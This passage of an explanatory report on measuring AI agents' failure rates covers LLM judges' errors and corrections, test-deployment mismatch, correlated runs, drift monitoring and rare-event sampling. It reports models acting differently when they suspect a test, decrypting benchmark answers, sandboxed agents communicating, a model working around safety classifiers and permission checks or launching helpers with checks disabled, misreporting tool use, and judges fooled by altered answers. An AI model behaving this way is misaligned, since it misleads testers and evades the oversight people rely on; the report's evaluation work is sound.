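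A second paper, *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025), lets a language model choose the actions in a Markov decision process. The tool describes the current state in a prompt, asks for an action and explores only the states that the model's choices can lead to. The prompt contains no history, so the model has no memory of earlier steps, and a fixed random seed means that the same prompt always gets the same answer. These two conditions make the abstraction exact, but the result applies only to a model without memory, with one seed, in an environment small enough to describe formally. The largest chain in the experiments with language models had 691 states.

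One test was Frozen Lake, a 4 × 4 grid of ice with holes, where the agent moves in its chosen direction only a third of the time. Four of the five small open models had a 96% to 98% chance of falling into a hole, compared with 18% for a network trained by reinforcement learning. The fifth model, Mistral 7B, had no chance of falling in, but it could reach only four squares, too few to get from the start to the goal. Its numbers of states and transitions match those of an agent that always answers "up" and slides back and forth along the top edge forever.

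## Who decides whether a run counts as a failure?

Comparing two chain lengths shows without error whether a run failed, but few failures of an AI agent are that simple to check. A program can check in the mail log whether a file went to an outside address, but deciding whether "the answer was harmful" or "the agent deceived the user" takes judgement. People are too slow and expensive to read thousands of runs, so testers usually use a second language model, called a judge. Judges make mistakes, and a Clopper-Pearson interval doesn't account for those mistakes.

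### What a program can check

*Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) uses programs to check for violations that show up in tool arguments, execution results or changes to the environment, and a language model to judge violations that depend on what a request or an action means. If a verdict remains unresolved and no violation has been found, the researchers leave the run out of the unsafe rate. Excluding these runs can bias the rate, just as dropping unfinished runs can, so the researchers also track how many runs received a verdict.

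*OpenAgentSafety* (Vijayvargiya, Soni and colleagues, 2025) applied both methods to the same runs. Scripts inspected the final state of files and websites, while GPT-4.1 acted as a judge and read the record of each run. Of the GPT-4o agent's runs that reached a risky point, the judge rated 66% unsafe and the scripts 33%. Some of this gap is intended, because the scripts can't detect failed attempts or harmful content. But across seven models, in 6% to 15% of tasks, the judge reported safe behaviour even though a script had found concrete harm. For Claude Sonnet 4, the judge missed harm in 15% of tasks, but both methods still gave an unsafe rate of 49% because the judge also flagged runs that the scripts passed.

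A grading program catches only the kinds of failure its author thought of. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, copied correct runs by agents that work with medical records and inserted one error into each copy. The benchmark's grading program passed all 38 runs from which Ghafouri had deleted a required laboratory check. Similarly, even if the tester labels every file in a simulated mailbox as confidential or not, a program that looks for the confidential files would miss an agent that paraphrases their contents in an email.

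### The rate that the judge reports

Suppose a share p of runs are failures. The judge misses a failure with probability m and flags a good run with probability f. Flagged runs are either failures that the judge caught, a share p(1 − m) of all runs, or false alarms, a share (1 − p)f. The observed rate is therefore

p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f.

If the true failure rate is 0.1%, the miss rate 10% and the false-alarm rate 1%, the observed failure rate is 0.09% + 0.999% ≈ 1.09%, about eleven times the true rate. Only one flagged run in twelve is a real failure. Halving the true rate would lower the observed rate from 1.09% to 1.04%, so a large improvement in safety would barely change the measured result.

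More runs narrow the confidence interval but don't correct the judge's errors. If the judge flags 11 of 1,000 runs, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is about 0.55% to 1.96%. After a million runs, it would be about 1.07% to 1.11%. Both intervals exclude the true failure rate, though the narrower one looks more convincing.

The two kinds of error cancel out when p = f/(m + f), which is 9.1% in this example. Below that, the judge overstates the failure rate, and above it the judge understates it. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026), the judge raised at most three false alarms in 200 trials but missed many true cases, so the paper treats its observed rate as a lower bound ("at least 10.91%"). That is reasonable for a common behaviour, but if the true rate were 0.1%, a false-alarm rate of 1.5% would produce far more false alarms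 than real failures.

A judge that flags no failures may also have missed some. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns in commercial transaction agents. If a judge misses 80% of failures and flags none of 1,000 runs, the 95% upper bound on the true failure rate is 1.5%, rather than the 0.3% given by the rule of three. Without human labels, the miss rate is unknown, so zero flags give no upper bound on the failure rate.

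### A test for unreliable verdicts

By 2002, Younes and Simmons had a test that allows for unreliable verdicts. They needed it for nested properties, where a smaller statistical test judges each run and is sometimes wrong. Their test also works with a language-model judge if the tester knows upper limits on m and f.

With only upper limits, each true rate p corresponds to a range of possible observed rates, from p(1 − m) to p + (1 − p)f. The standard sequential test compares how likely the verdicts are under two failure rates. The modified test makes this comparison with the least favourable values in the two ranges, and stops only if even they support the decision. (The printed acceptance conditions are the wrong way round here too.)

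The table is for the company that wants to release its email agent if the leak rate is 1% and hold it back if the rate is 2%, with a 5% chance of either error. Every row except the first assumes a miss rate of at most 10%. The last column gives the fastest possible release, which happens when the judge flags nothing.

| False-alarm rate, at most | Observed if true rate is 1% | Observed if true rate is 2% | Runs before release |
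|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 1% | 2% | 291 |
| 0.1% | 0.90% to 1.10% | 1.80% to 2.10% | 414 |
| 0.5% | 0.90% to 1.50% | 1.80% to 2.49% | 950 |
| 1% | 0.90% to 1.99% | 1.80% to 2.98% | never |

In the last row the two ranges overlap, so an observed rate of 1.9% could come from either true rate, and no number of runs will let the test decide between them. In the other rows, the company will usually need more runs than the table shows, because a judge that raises false alarms will normally flag at least one.

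For a nested property, the tester can reduce the errors by taking more samples inside each run. The tester has to measure a language-model judge's error rates using runs whose correct verdicts are known.

### How often judges are wrong about safety

In three papers from 2026, the judge's agreement with human labels ranged from 85% to 96%. In *LPS-Bench*, which tests agents that operate computers, the judge matched the human verdict on 202 of 210 runs, or 96%. In *DailySafe*, which covers everyday conversations with images, Claude Opus 5.5 matched it on 269 of 300, or 90%. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, two people labeled 160 runs and agreed on 128, and the judge matched their verdict on 109 of those, or 85%. The two people disagreed on the other 32 runs, so p itself was uncertain.

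To correct a failure rate for the judge's mistakes, the tester needs to know both the share of failures the judge misses (m) and the share of successful runs it wrongly flags (f). A single agreement figure isn't enough. If one run in a thousand fails, a judge that never flags anything agrees with the truth 99.9% of the time but misses every failure.

Ghafouri's experiment measured both how often judges flag correct runs and how often they catch faulty ones. Six open models judged 193 correct runs and 416 with an inserted error. When the judges saw only the task and the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of correct runs, and they flagged faulty runs with an unchanged answer no more often than that. When they also saw the agent's actions and the records it had retrieved, they flagged 6% to 8% of correct runs and caught close to nine in ten of the faulty runs with an unchanged answer. But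 if only 0.1% of runs truly fail, a false-alarm rate of 7% is still 70 times the failure rate.

Combining the judges with a stricter rule-based checker caught 97% of the inserted errors. Ghafouri had used the same checker to select the correct runs, so the experiment can't show how often it raises false alarms.

Automated judges do worst in tests with deliberate attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 answers that one automated judge had flagged as harmful. People considered only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. On a balanced selection of these answers, four other judges did little better than guessing. These answers were harder to judge than average, because one judge had already flagged them all. Nobody labelled the unflagged answers, so the study can't be used to estimate how many harmful ones that judge missed.

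The paper corrects attack success rates by multiplying them by the share of the judge's flags that are correct. In one comparison, this moved Best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 variations of a request, from the highest success rate to the lowest. Each variation gives the judge another chance to be wrong. With a false-alarm rate of 1% and independent errors, a campaign of 200 harmless answers would count as a successful attack 87% of the time. Adding judges does not reliably fix this, since the paper reports requests on which the judges nearly all agreed and were mostly wrong.

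### Correcting the rate with human labels

Solving the equation for the observed rate gives the true one:

p = (observed rate − f) / (1 − m − f).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the example, (0.01089 − 0.01)/0.89 gives back 0.1%. In practice, the tester estimates m and f by having people label a sample of runs that the judge has also labelled.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, simulated a judge that accepted 30% of wrong answers and rejected 10% of correct ones. With 1,000 judged answers, nominal 95% intervals around the judge's raw rate almost never contained the true rate. Intervals corrected with 200 human labels contained it about 95% of the time. The corrected intervals account for uncertainty in the judge's error rates, m and f, as well as in the observed rate.

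When failures are rare, this uncertainty can make the correction useless. Suppose people label 1,000 runs as good and the judge flagged ten of them as failures. The 95% interval for f is then 0.48% to 1.83%. Even if the observed rate of 1.09% and the miss rate of 10% were exact, the corrected failure rate could be anywhere from 0 to 0.68%. Measuring f to within 0.05 percentage points, half the true failure rate, would take about 150,000 labelled runs. Labelling 1,000 random runs instead and finding one failure would give an upper limit of 0.56% on the failure rate without using the judge.

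In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) worked out when a judge is worth using to test whether a failure rate is below a limit. Their method converts the limit into the rate that the judge would report there. For a judge with a miss rate (m) of 10% and a false-alarm rate (f) of 1%, a limit of 2% becomes 2.78%. The system passes if the judge's reported rate is below that figure by a margin that covers the uncertainty in both samples. By their formula, if the true failure rate is 1%, this judge would need a false-alarm rate below about 0.45% to beat a test that uses the human labels alone. The method relies on normal approximations, which they warn may be imprecise for rare failures.

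*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to estimate the failure rate without estimating m and f separately. The tester takes the judge's rate on all runs and adds the human rate minus the judge's rate on the labelled runs. Suppose the judge flags 3% of 10,000 runs, and on 500 labelled runs people find 2.0% failures while the judge flags 2.8%. The estimate is then 3 + 2.0 − 2.8 = 2.2%. The method makes no assumption about the judge's accuracy, but a better judge gives a narrower confidence interval.

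However, the labelled runs must resemble the rest. A tester might collect a set in which half the runs are failures, because a random sample would contain too few to measure m. The judge with m = 10% and f = 1% would flag 45.5% of that set, 4.5 points below the true 50%. If the true failure rate in the other runs is 0.1%, the judge would flag 1.09% of them, and adding 4.5 points would give 5.6%. Lee and colleagues point out that Rogan and Gladen's formula still works here, provided that m and f are the same in both sets.

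### Stopping a run on the judge's score

Some judges score an agent after every step, so that a monitor can stop a run that is going wrong. Each score is another chance for a false alarm. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, present a way to limit the chance of stopping a successful run at any step. It uses labelled runs in two stages:

1. On one group of runs, a simple classifier learns how much likelier the scores so far are in a failed run than in a successful one. This is the same kind of ratio as in Wald's test.
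2. On a second group, the method records the highest ratio that each successful run reached. It then sets the alarm threshold so that few successful runs would cross it, with an allowance for the limited number of runs.

If the ratio were exact, Ville's theorem would give the threshold without the second stage. With the paper's settings, the second group must contain at least 49 successful runs for a false-alarm limit of 10%, and at least 765 for a limit of 1%.

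Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on six sets of mathematics problems and factual questions. On HotpotQA, one of these sets, with a limit of 40%, the method stopped 31% of successful runs and 78% of failed ones. Using the judge's raw score as the cut-off stopped 60% of successful runs and 84% of failed ones.

"Failed" here means the final answer was wrong. Sadhuka and colleagues leave unsafe runs to future work. A safety tester would probably care more about missed failures, and the method can limit those instead if it uses failed runs in place of successful ones. It would then need at least 49 labelled failures for a miss rate of 10%. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the tester would have to label about 49,000 random runs to find them.

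### When the correction fails

All these corrections assume that the judge has the same error rates on new runs as on the labelled ones. Fiedler (2026) tested this with exam questions in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. On biology answers, one judge's value of 1 − m − f was 0.53 when the answers came from the model Qwen 2.5 and 0.18 when they came from Gemma 3. Applying error rates measured on one model's answers to another's can reverse a comparison, and Fiedler found a case where the corrected interval put the worse model clearly ahead. A weak judge makes such errors larger because the formula divides by 1 − m − f. When that quantity is 0.18, a one-point mistake in f moves the estimate by more than five points.

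Safety verdicts have the same problem. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) describes a test in which an automated judge understated the robustness of Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 11.1% and that of OpenAI's o1 by 4.5%. This made o1 look significantly safer than Claude, although the two models' robustness was 90% and 92% according to human labels. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changing only the style of the answers could raise a judge's miss rate by up to 24 percentage points.

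The assumption is least safe when the tested system or its attacker can influence the judge. Eiras and colleagues altered harmful answers so that some judges passed all of them. One of the attacks in *A Coin Flip for Safety* uses a judge's verdicts to improve its prompts, so the prompts may end up triggering false alarms instead of causing harm. An agent can also influence a judge without trying to. In Ghafouri's experiment, adding the agent's own reasoning to the record lowered the detection rate for misreported medical values by 18 percentage points. An agent that can tamper with the evaluation might not need to persuade the judge.

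The judge's error rates on ordinary runs don't carry over to runs under attack, so the tester needs human labels for a random sample of the attacked runs, including runs that the judge passed.

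## Are test runs independent samples of what happens in deployment?

Even with a perfect judge, a failure rate measured in tests applies to real use only under three conditions. The test tasks must follow the deployment distribution, which is how often each input and situation occurs in real use. The runs must be independent of each other, and the system must not change between testing and use. Bitcoin mining nearly meets all three conditions, but an AI agent can violate them all at once.

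### Tasks that the test leaves out

A test suite for the email agent contains the tasks its authors thought of. Suppose the suite represents most real tasks perfectly but leaves out a share d of them. If the agent fails in a share r of the omitted tasks, its failure rate in deployment is

(1 − d) × p_test + d × r.

Nobody has tested the omitted tasks, so the failure rate on them, r, could be anything from 0 to 1. If one real task in 200 is of a kind the tests omit, an agent that fails 0.1% of test runs could fail as many as about 0.6% of tasks in deployment, however many test runs there are. To claim that failures are rarer than one in a thousand, a tester needs a suite that covers more than 99.9% of real use, or some other reason to think that the agent behaves well on the rest.

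The problem is easier to correct if the suite contains every kind of task but in the wrong proportions. In the earlier example of 1,000 logged runs, the email agent leaked in 20 of the 100 runs where it had opened a confidential file and in none of the other 900, for an overall leak rate of 2%. At a law firm where the agent opens confidential files in 60% of runs, the expected leak rate is 60% × 20% = 12%. Customers can do this calculation themselves if the tester publishes a separate rate for each kind of task.

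Reweighting assumes that the agent performs equally well on all tasks of one kind, but small differences in wording can change how well it does. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in families of four closely related prompts. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and the variants in a family. All five scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough, so they were able to answer the questions but did not do so reliably.

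These figures don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. This selection makes the exam good at exposing weaknesses, but its failure rates are presumably higher than those on easy questions in general.

### Tasks that look like tests

A model can also behave differently because a task resembles a test, even if the same task occurs in real use. Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". The suspicion may be explicit in the model's reasoning or visible only in its internal activity.

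In an extreme case, a model's recognition that it is being tested changes what the test measures. BrowseComp tests how well models find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised the test and decrypted the test's answers. A correct answer obtained this way is not evidence that the model can find the information by searching.

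Counting a model's remarks about being tested is a poor way to measure awareness. *Evaluation Awareness*, a page of notes on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model made about 30% more such remarks than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to more refusals and a change in how the model phrased them.

In Anthropic's newer measure, an investigator reviews each transcript of an automated behavioural audit using interpretability tools, which translate the model's internal activity into something people can read. A judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a concrete choice. cheema (2026) collected the results from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

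| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |

The post's main complaint is that the card gives little information about whether awareness made Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, the 43% puts only a very loose limit on the error in a failure rate. Suppose a model fails in 0.5% of test runs, and awareness prevented every failure in the 43% of runs where it shaped a choice. If those runs were otherwise like the rest, the failure rate without awareness would be 0.5% / 0.57 ≈ 0.9%, less than twice the measured rate. But if those runs contained the most tempting or dangerous situations, the model might have failed in all of them outside a test, and the rate could be as high as 43.5%. The notes on Mythos Preview give some reason to worry about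 this, because they list the most extreme scenarios among the main places where that model clearly remarked on being tested.

Testers can measure part of the effect by changing only the cues that a run is a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (LessWrong, 2026), peralice used a programming environment with a tempting shortcut and, in some runs, told the model in one line of the prompt that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. This cut the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut from 34% to 7%. For Claude Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%.

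This experiment took a few days and used a single environment, which peralice chose because an earlier experiment had shown a telling change there. The post describes the results as very tentative, but the gap for Fable 5.2 is far too large to be sampling error. The experiment shows only what happens when suspicion increases. Fable 5.2 may already have suspected a test in many of the runs without the extra line, in which case it would take the shortcut more than 34% of the time in real work.

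### Runs that have something in common

Test runs are not independent if one can affect another, as when an agent leaves behind a file that a later run finds, or when two runs share memory. Separate sandboxes are meant to prevent this, but they don't always work. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes had communicated during an evaluation.

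Sharing a server can also make runs statistically dependent. Computers round the results of additions, so the order of the additions can slightly change the total. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server that processes many requests together may add numbers in a different order when it is busy. The difference is tiny, but even at temperature zero it can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ. Runs from the same busy minute therefore share a condition that is absent on a quiet test server. Testers can average this out by spreading their runs at random over different hours and machines.

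Repeating the same tasks probably matters more. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) used 50 answers from the small model Qwen3-8B to every question in six benchmarks. The researchers randomly split each question's answers into two sets of 25 and compared how often the model was right in each. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was about 0.85 or higher on every benchmark. It would have been near zero if all the questions had been equally hard, so the model's failures were concentrated in particular questions.

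Concentrated failures make a test less informative than its number of runs suggests. Suppose a tester makes n runs in groups of m, where each group uses one task. Write v = p(1 − p) for the variance of a single verdict and ρ for the correlation between two verdicts from the same group. The m verdicts in a group contribute mv to the variance of the group's total, and the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of different verdicts contribute ρv each. The variance is therefore 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be if the runs were independent, and the n runs give only as much precision as

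n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The next table gives this effective number of runs for an email agent tested on 20 simulated mailboxes, with the runs divided equally among them.

| Correlation ρ | 1,000 runs | 1,000,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 671 | 1,996 |
| 0.1 | 169 | 200 |
| 0.2 | 93 | 100 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 |

If the correlation between runs on the same mailbox is 0.2, a million runs across 20 mailboxes give about as much information as 100 independent runs. Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to notice in a small test, reduces the million runs to the equivalent of about 2,000 independent ones.

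Dependence between runs matters most for claims about rare failures. By the rule of three, 1,000 independent runs without a leak put the leak rate below 0.3% with 95% confidence. If the runs came from 20 randomly chosen mailboxes and nobody knows how leaks cluster, the tester has to allow for an agent that always leaks from some mailboxes and never from others. In that case, the 1,000 clean runs provide no more evidence than 20 would, and the upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%. Using a new mailbox for every run restores the 0.3% bound, provided that the mailboxes are independent draws. If a single program wrote them all from one template, they may all lack the same conditions that trigger leaks.

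### Copies that fail together

Two miners can work on the same block without affecting each other's chances, because each tries different numbers. But copies of a language model have the same weights and often the same instructions and tools, so an email that makes one copy leak a file will probably make another copy leak too.

A correct estimate of the average failure rate can hide the risk of many copies failing at once. Suppose 1,000 companies each use a copy of the email agent, and each copy has a 0.1% chance of leaking on a given day. On average, one copy leaks per day. If the copies fail independently, the chance that ten or more leak on the same day is about one in ten million. But the average would be the same if no copy leaked on 999 days out of 1,000 and one widely circulated email made every copy leak on the remaining day. In that case, the chance of 1,000 leaks on a given day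 is 0.1%.

Correlation also weakens safeguards that use one copy to check another. If two reviewers each approve a dangerous message with probability p, and their mistakes have correlation ρ, both approve it with probability

p² + ρp(1 − p).

If two reviewers are each wrong 1% of the time and their errors are independent, both would be wrong one time in 10,000. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, both would be wrong about one time in 200, so adding the second reviewer would only halve the risk of relying on one.

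Statistical model checking can estimate these joint risks if the tester treats the whole group as the system. One run could then be a day in which 1,000 copies receive some of the same emails, and the tester would check the property "at least ten copies leak". Such a run takes a thousand times as much computation as a day with one copy, and the result depends heavily on how many emails the copies share, which is another unknown feature of the deployment distribution.

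Testing two reviewers together takes little effort. The tester gives both the same messages and counts how often both are wrong, instead of multiplying their separate error rates.

### Estimates that expire

A failure rate applies only to the combination of weights, instructions, tools and safeguards that was tested. According to Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights but different safeguards. Anthropic also found in tests of Mythos 5.1 that the safety instructions on its website, claude.ai, improved how the model handled harmful requests. A company that replaces those instructions with its own can't assume that the published rate still applies.

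A company knows it needs new test runs after it changes something itself. Unannounced changes are harder to handle, such as when the provider updates the model, a search tool starts returning different pages, or users find a new purpose for the agent.

One approach is to compare the agent's answers before and after a suspected change. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, describe a test that works for any model whose answers the tester can sample:

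1. Collect k answers under the old conditions and k under the new ones.
2. Compute how similar the old answers are to each other and how similar they are to the new ones, then measure the distance between the two sets of similarities.
3. Shuffle the labels "old" and "new" many times and recompute the distance each time. If few shuffles produce a distance as large as the real one, the answers have probably changed.

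In one experiment, with the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the test detected only 2% to 23% of real changes, depending on which of eight models the researchers used. For two models, it did worse than raising alarms at random. If such a test raises no alarm, that is therefore only weak evidence that nothing has changed.

The shuffling test also uses a fixed number of answers, so continuous monitoring needs a sequential method. If a company ran the shuffling test every day at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and the daily results were independent, it would have a 79% chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days.

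The cumulative sum test, which E. S. Page published in 1954, adapts Wald's running score for this purpose. Suppose the email agent leaked in 1% of test runs and the company wants to know quickly if the rate rises to 5%. Each leak adds ln(0.05/0.01) ≈ 1.609 to the score, and each clean run subtracts ln(0.99/0.95) ≈ 0.041. The score starts at zero and never goes below it. Otherwise, months of clean runs would push it so far down that a later rise in leaks would take a long time to show.

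If the company sets the alarm at a score of 7, five leaks trigger it if there are at most 25 clean runs between the first and the fifth. Each additional leak allows about 39 more clean runs. While the true leak rate stays at 1%, a false alarm occurs about once every 75,000 runs. If the rate jumps to 5%, the alarm comes after about 160 runs on average, by which time the agent has leaked about eight times.

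Rarer failures take much longer to detect. If the rate rises from 0.01% to 0.05%, the same alarm level still requires about eight leaks, but they take about 16,000 runs to occur. A company may not want to wait for eight leaks, so it makes sense to monitor near misses too, such as when another safeguard blocks an attempt to attach a confidential file. Near misses are more frequent, but their rate can change even if the number of leaks doesn't.

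The monitor also needs a verdict on every deployed run. If a language model supplies the verdicts, an update by its provider may change them and set off the alarm. Rejudging a fixed set of old runs at regular intervals would reveal such a change.

### Estimating from deployment logs

The best reply to many of these objections is to count failures in real use instead of in a laboratory. Deployed runs follow the deployment distribution by definition. If the agent sometimes mistakes real work for a test, the sample includes those mistakes at the rate they occur in deployment, so evaluation awareness no longer biases the estimate.

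Computer scientists studied this setting long before language-model agents existed. Sen and colleagues introduced a method in 2004 that uses only recorded runs, and Younes revised it a year later. Younes uses the term "black box" for a system whose probability law nobody fully knows.

Suppose the claim to be tested is that a property holds with probability at least θ. The property held in d of n recorded runs. The method calculates two p-values. The p-value for accepting the claim is the probability of d or more successes if the true probability were exactly θ. The p-value for rejecting it is the probability of d or fewer successes under the same assumption. The analyst reports the answer with the smaller p-value, along with that p-value. For example, if θ is 0.9 and the property held in 63 of 100 runs, the p-value for rejecting the claim is about 5 × 10⁻¹³, which is overwhelming evidence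 against it.

A p-value is a weaker guarantee than the error bounds of Wald's test, which the tester sets in advance. An analyst working from recordings is limited to the evidence they contain. If the true probability is just below θ, the method will accept the false claim almost half the time. The p-value will usually be large in such cases, which is a sign that the answer is unreliable, but no method can make up for having too few recordings.

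Younes found several faults in the earlier version. Sen and colleagues accepted the claim whenever the observed frequency was at least θ. With 5 successes in 501 runs and a θ of 1%, this rule rejects the claim with a p-value of 0.614, even though accepting it would have given a lower p-value, 0.562. This matters little in practice, since neither p-value is small enough to support a conclusion. More seriously, their experiments gave the impression that the method keeps gathering runs until it reaches a small p-value. Koushik Sen told Younes that the team had in fact chosen the sample sizes by hand after earlier trials.

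A company that adds new logs every week until the p-value is small enough will too often stop when chance has made the results look better than they are, as will a tester who stops when an interval looks narrow. The company can use the Clopper-Pearson interval if it fixes the period in advance and the runs are independent. To check the results every week, it needs a confidence sequence.

Logs also contain runs that ended before anyone could tell whether they would fail, because the user closed the window, the budget ran out, or a safeguard stopped a run that looked suspicious. In Younes's example of 39 successes and 61 undecided runs, dropping the undecided ones made a false claim look well supported. His remedy is to calculate each p-value twice, once as if all the undecided runs had succeeded and once as if none had. The p-value for accepting the claim then lies anywhere between 0.00003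 and almost 1, and the p-value for rejecting it anywhere between practically 0 and 1, so these runs don't settle the question.

The same calculation works for a failure rate. Suppose a company has logs of 10,000 runs of its email agent, with 5 leaks and 200 runs that a safeguard stopped early. Dropping the 200 runs gives a 95% interval of about 0.02% to 0.12%. Counting them all as clean for the lower end and all as leaks for the upper end widens the interval to about 0.02% to 2.3%. The company should use the wider interval to estimate how the agent would behave without the safeguard, since the stopped runs are the most likely to have ended in a leak. If the company wants to know the risk with the safeguard in place, and the safeguard reliably prevents leaks, then the 200 runs count as completed runs without a leak.

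Rates published from monitoring also depend on the unit counted. When Anthropic monitored internal use of Claude Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or starting helper agents with the checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A completion is a single response from the model, and one run of an agent can contain hundreds. At a rate of 0.01% and 200 completions per run, up to 2% of runs could contain such an incident, though the share is much lower if the incidents cluster in a few runs. The figure also includes only what the monitoring caught, and Anthropic ranks Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models it has tested at completing covert side tasks without detection.

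A system has no deployment logs before its release, so logs can't replace tests at that stage. A company can partly make up for this by drawing tasks at random from the previous version's logs and running the new version on them in a sandbox. This gives the tester realistic tasks and as many runs as needed. But the new version may attract different uses, and the sandbox may still look like a test.

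Attacks are the biggest gap in the logs. If one run in 100,000 contains a serious attack, a million logged runs contain about ten. Even if all ten attacks failed, the 95% upper bound on an attack's chance of success would be 26%. The million runs can therefore give a precise failure rate for ordinary use but almost no information about the agent's resistance to attack. A longer record would not necessarily help, since the five years of Bitcoin records in the consensus-delay study mostly covered a network that nobody was attacking.

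A company could instead take the failure rate in ordinary use from its logs and the success rate of attacks from campaigns by automated attackers, then weight the two by how often attacks occur. The weights are the weak point because they rely on past attack rates. Even if only one run in 100,000 was an attack last year, a published method for hijacking the agent could multiply that rate within a day.

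## Can the method reach the very small probabilities that safety claims need?

Plain sampling works well for failures that happen once in a hundred runs. A company whose email agent handles a million tasks a day has to worry about much rarer failures, because a leak in one run per million would still mean about one leak a day.

### What plain sampling costs

By the rule of three, a tester needs about 3/p runs without a failure to claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p. Measuring the rate takes far more runs. For rare events, as Budde and colleagues note, an analyst may prefer an error limit relative to p instead of an absolute one. Over k runs, the observed frequency has a standard deviation of about √(p/k) when p is small. Setting 1.96 standard deviations equal to a tenth of p gives

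k ≈ 1.96² / (0.1² × p) ≈ 384/p.

The table uses Bhardwaj's prices per run, the lower from his experiments and the higher for a complex task with a leading model.

| Failure rate | Clean runs needed | Cost at $0.03 | Cost at $5 to $15 | Runs to estimate within 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | $90 | $15,000 to $45,000 | 384,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | $90,000 | $15 million to $45 million | 384 million |
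| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | $90 million | $15 billion to $45 billion | 384 billion |

The Bitcoin attacker with 10% of the hash rate who starts six blocks behind has a 1 in 531,441 chance of catching up. Estimating that probability to within 10% takes about 204 million runs. A program that simulates 100,000 races per second would finish in about 34 minutes. The same number of agent runs would cost $6 million at the lowest price in the table and at least $1 billion at the others.

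In OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took the openings of real ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next reply and graded the results. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases. They point out that a sample of one million would probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. The chance of such a failure appearing in the sample is about 10%.

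Their largest forecasting error for one release, GPT-5.4, was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the rate after release was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The error arose mainly because the simulated environment differed from the real one, not because there were too few runs.

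### Why testing alone cannot show extreme reliability

Aircraft engineers faced this problem with their most critical systems, where the target was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no test could confirm such a figure. A test would need about 3 billion hours without a failure, which is 340,000 years for one copy of the system or 340 years for a thousand copies.

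Engineers had hoped to avoid such long tests by building several versions of a program separately and multiplying their failure rates. Butler and Finelli objected that the versions might fail together. Measuring how often they do would take as long as testing the whole system.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion that year by a Bayesian argument. In terms of runs, suppose that before testing, a tester considers every failure rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. After n clean runs, the chance that the next m are also clean is

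(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

After 1,000 clean runs, the chance of another 1,000 is only about 50%, and the chance of another million is 0.1%.

One reply is that testers usually have evidence besides the test results. Suppose a proof or a thorough inspection justifies 90% confidence that a system cannot fail at all. After n clean runs, the chance that the next n are also clean is at least 97%, whatever the tester believes about how often the system would fail if it can. In 2012 Littlewood and John Rushby applied a related idea to systems with a backup. If the main part fails on one task in a thousand, and there is at most a 1% chance that a much simpler backup has any fault, the chance that both fail on the same task is at most one in 100,000.

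The 90% and the 1% in these examples don't come from testing. They could be reasonable for a short program that blocks messages to outside addresses, but nobody has similar grounds for saying a language model cannot fail. Another reply is to keep sampling but choose the runs differently.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes failures more common and then corrects for the change:

1. The tester alters the system so that it fails more often, and runs the altered version N times.
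2. Each failing run gets a weight, which is the probability of that exact run in the original system divided by its probability in the altered one.
3. The estimate is the sum of these weights divided by N.

In symbols,

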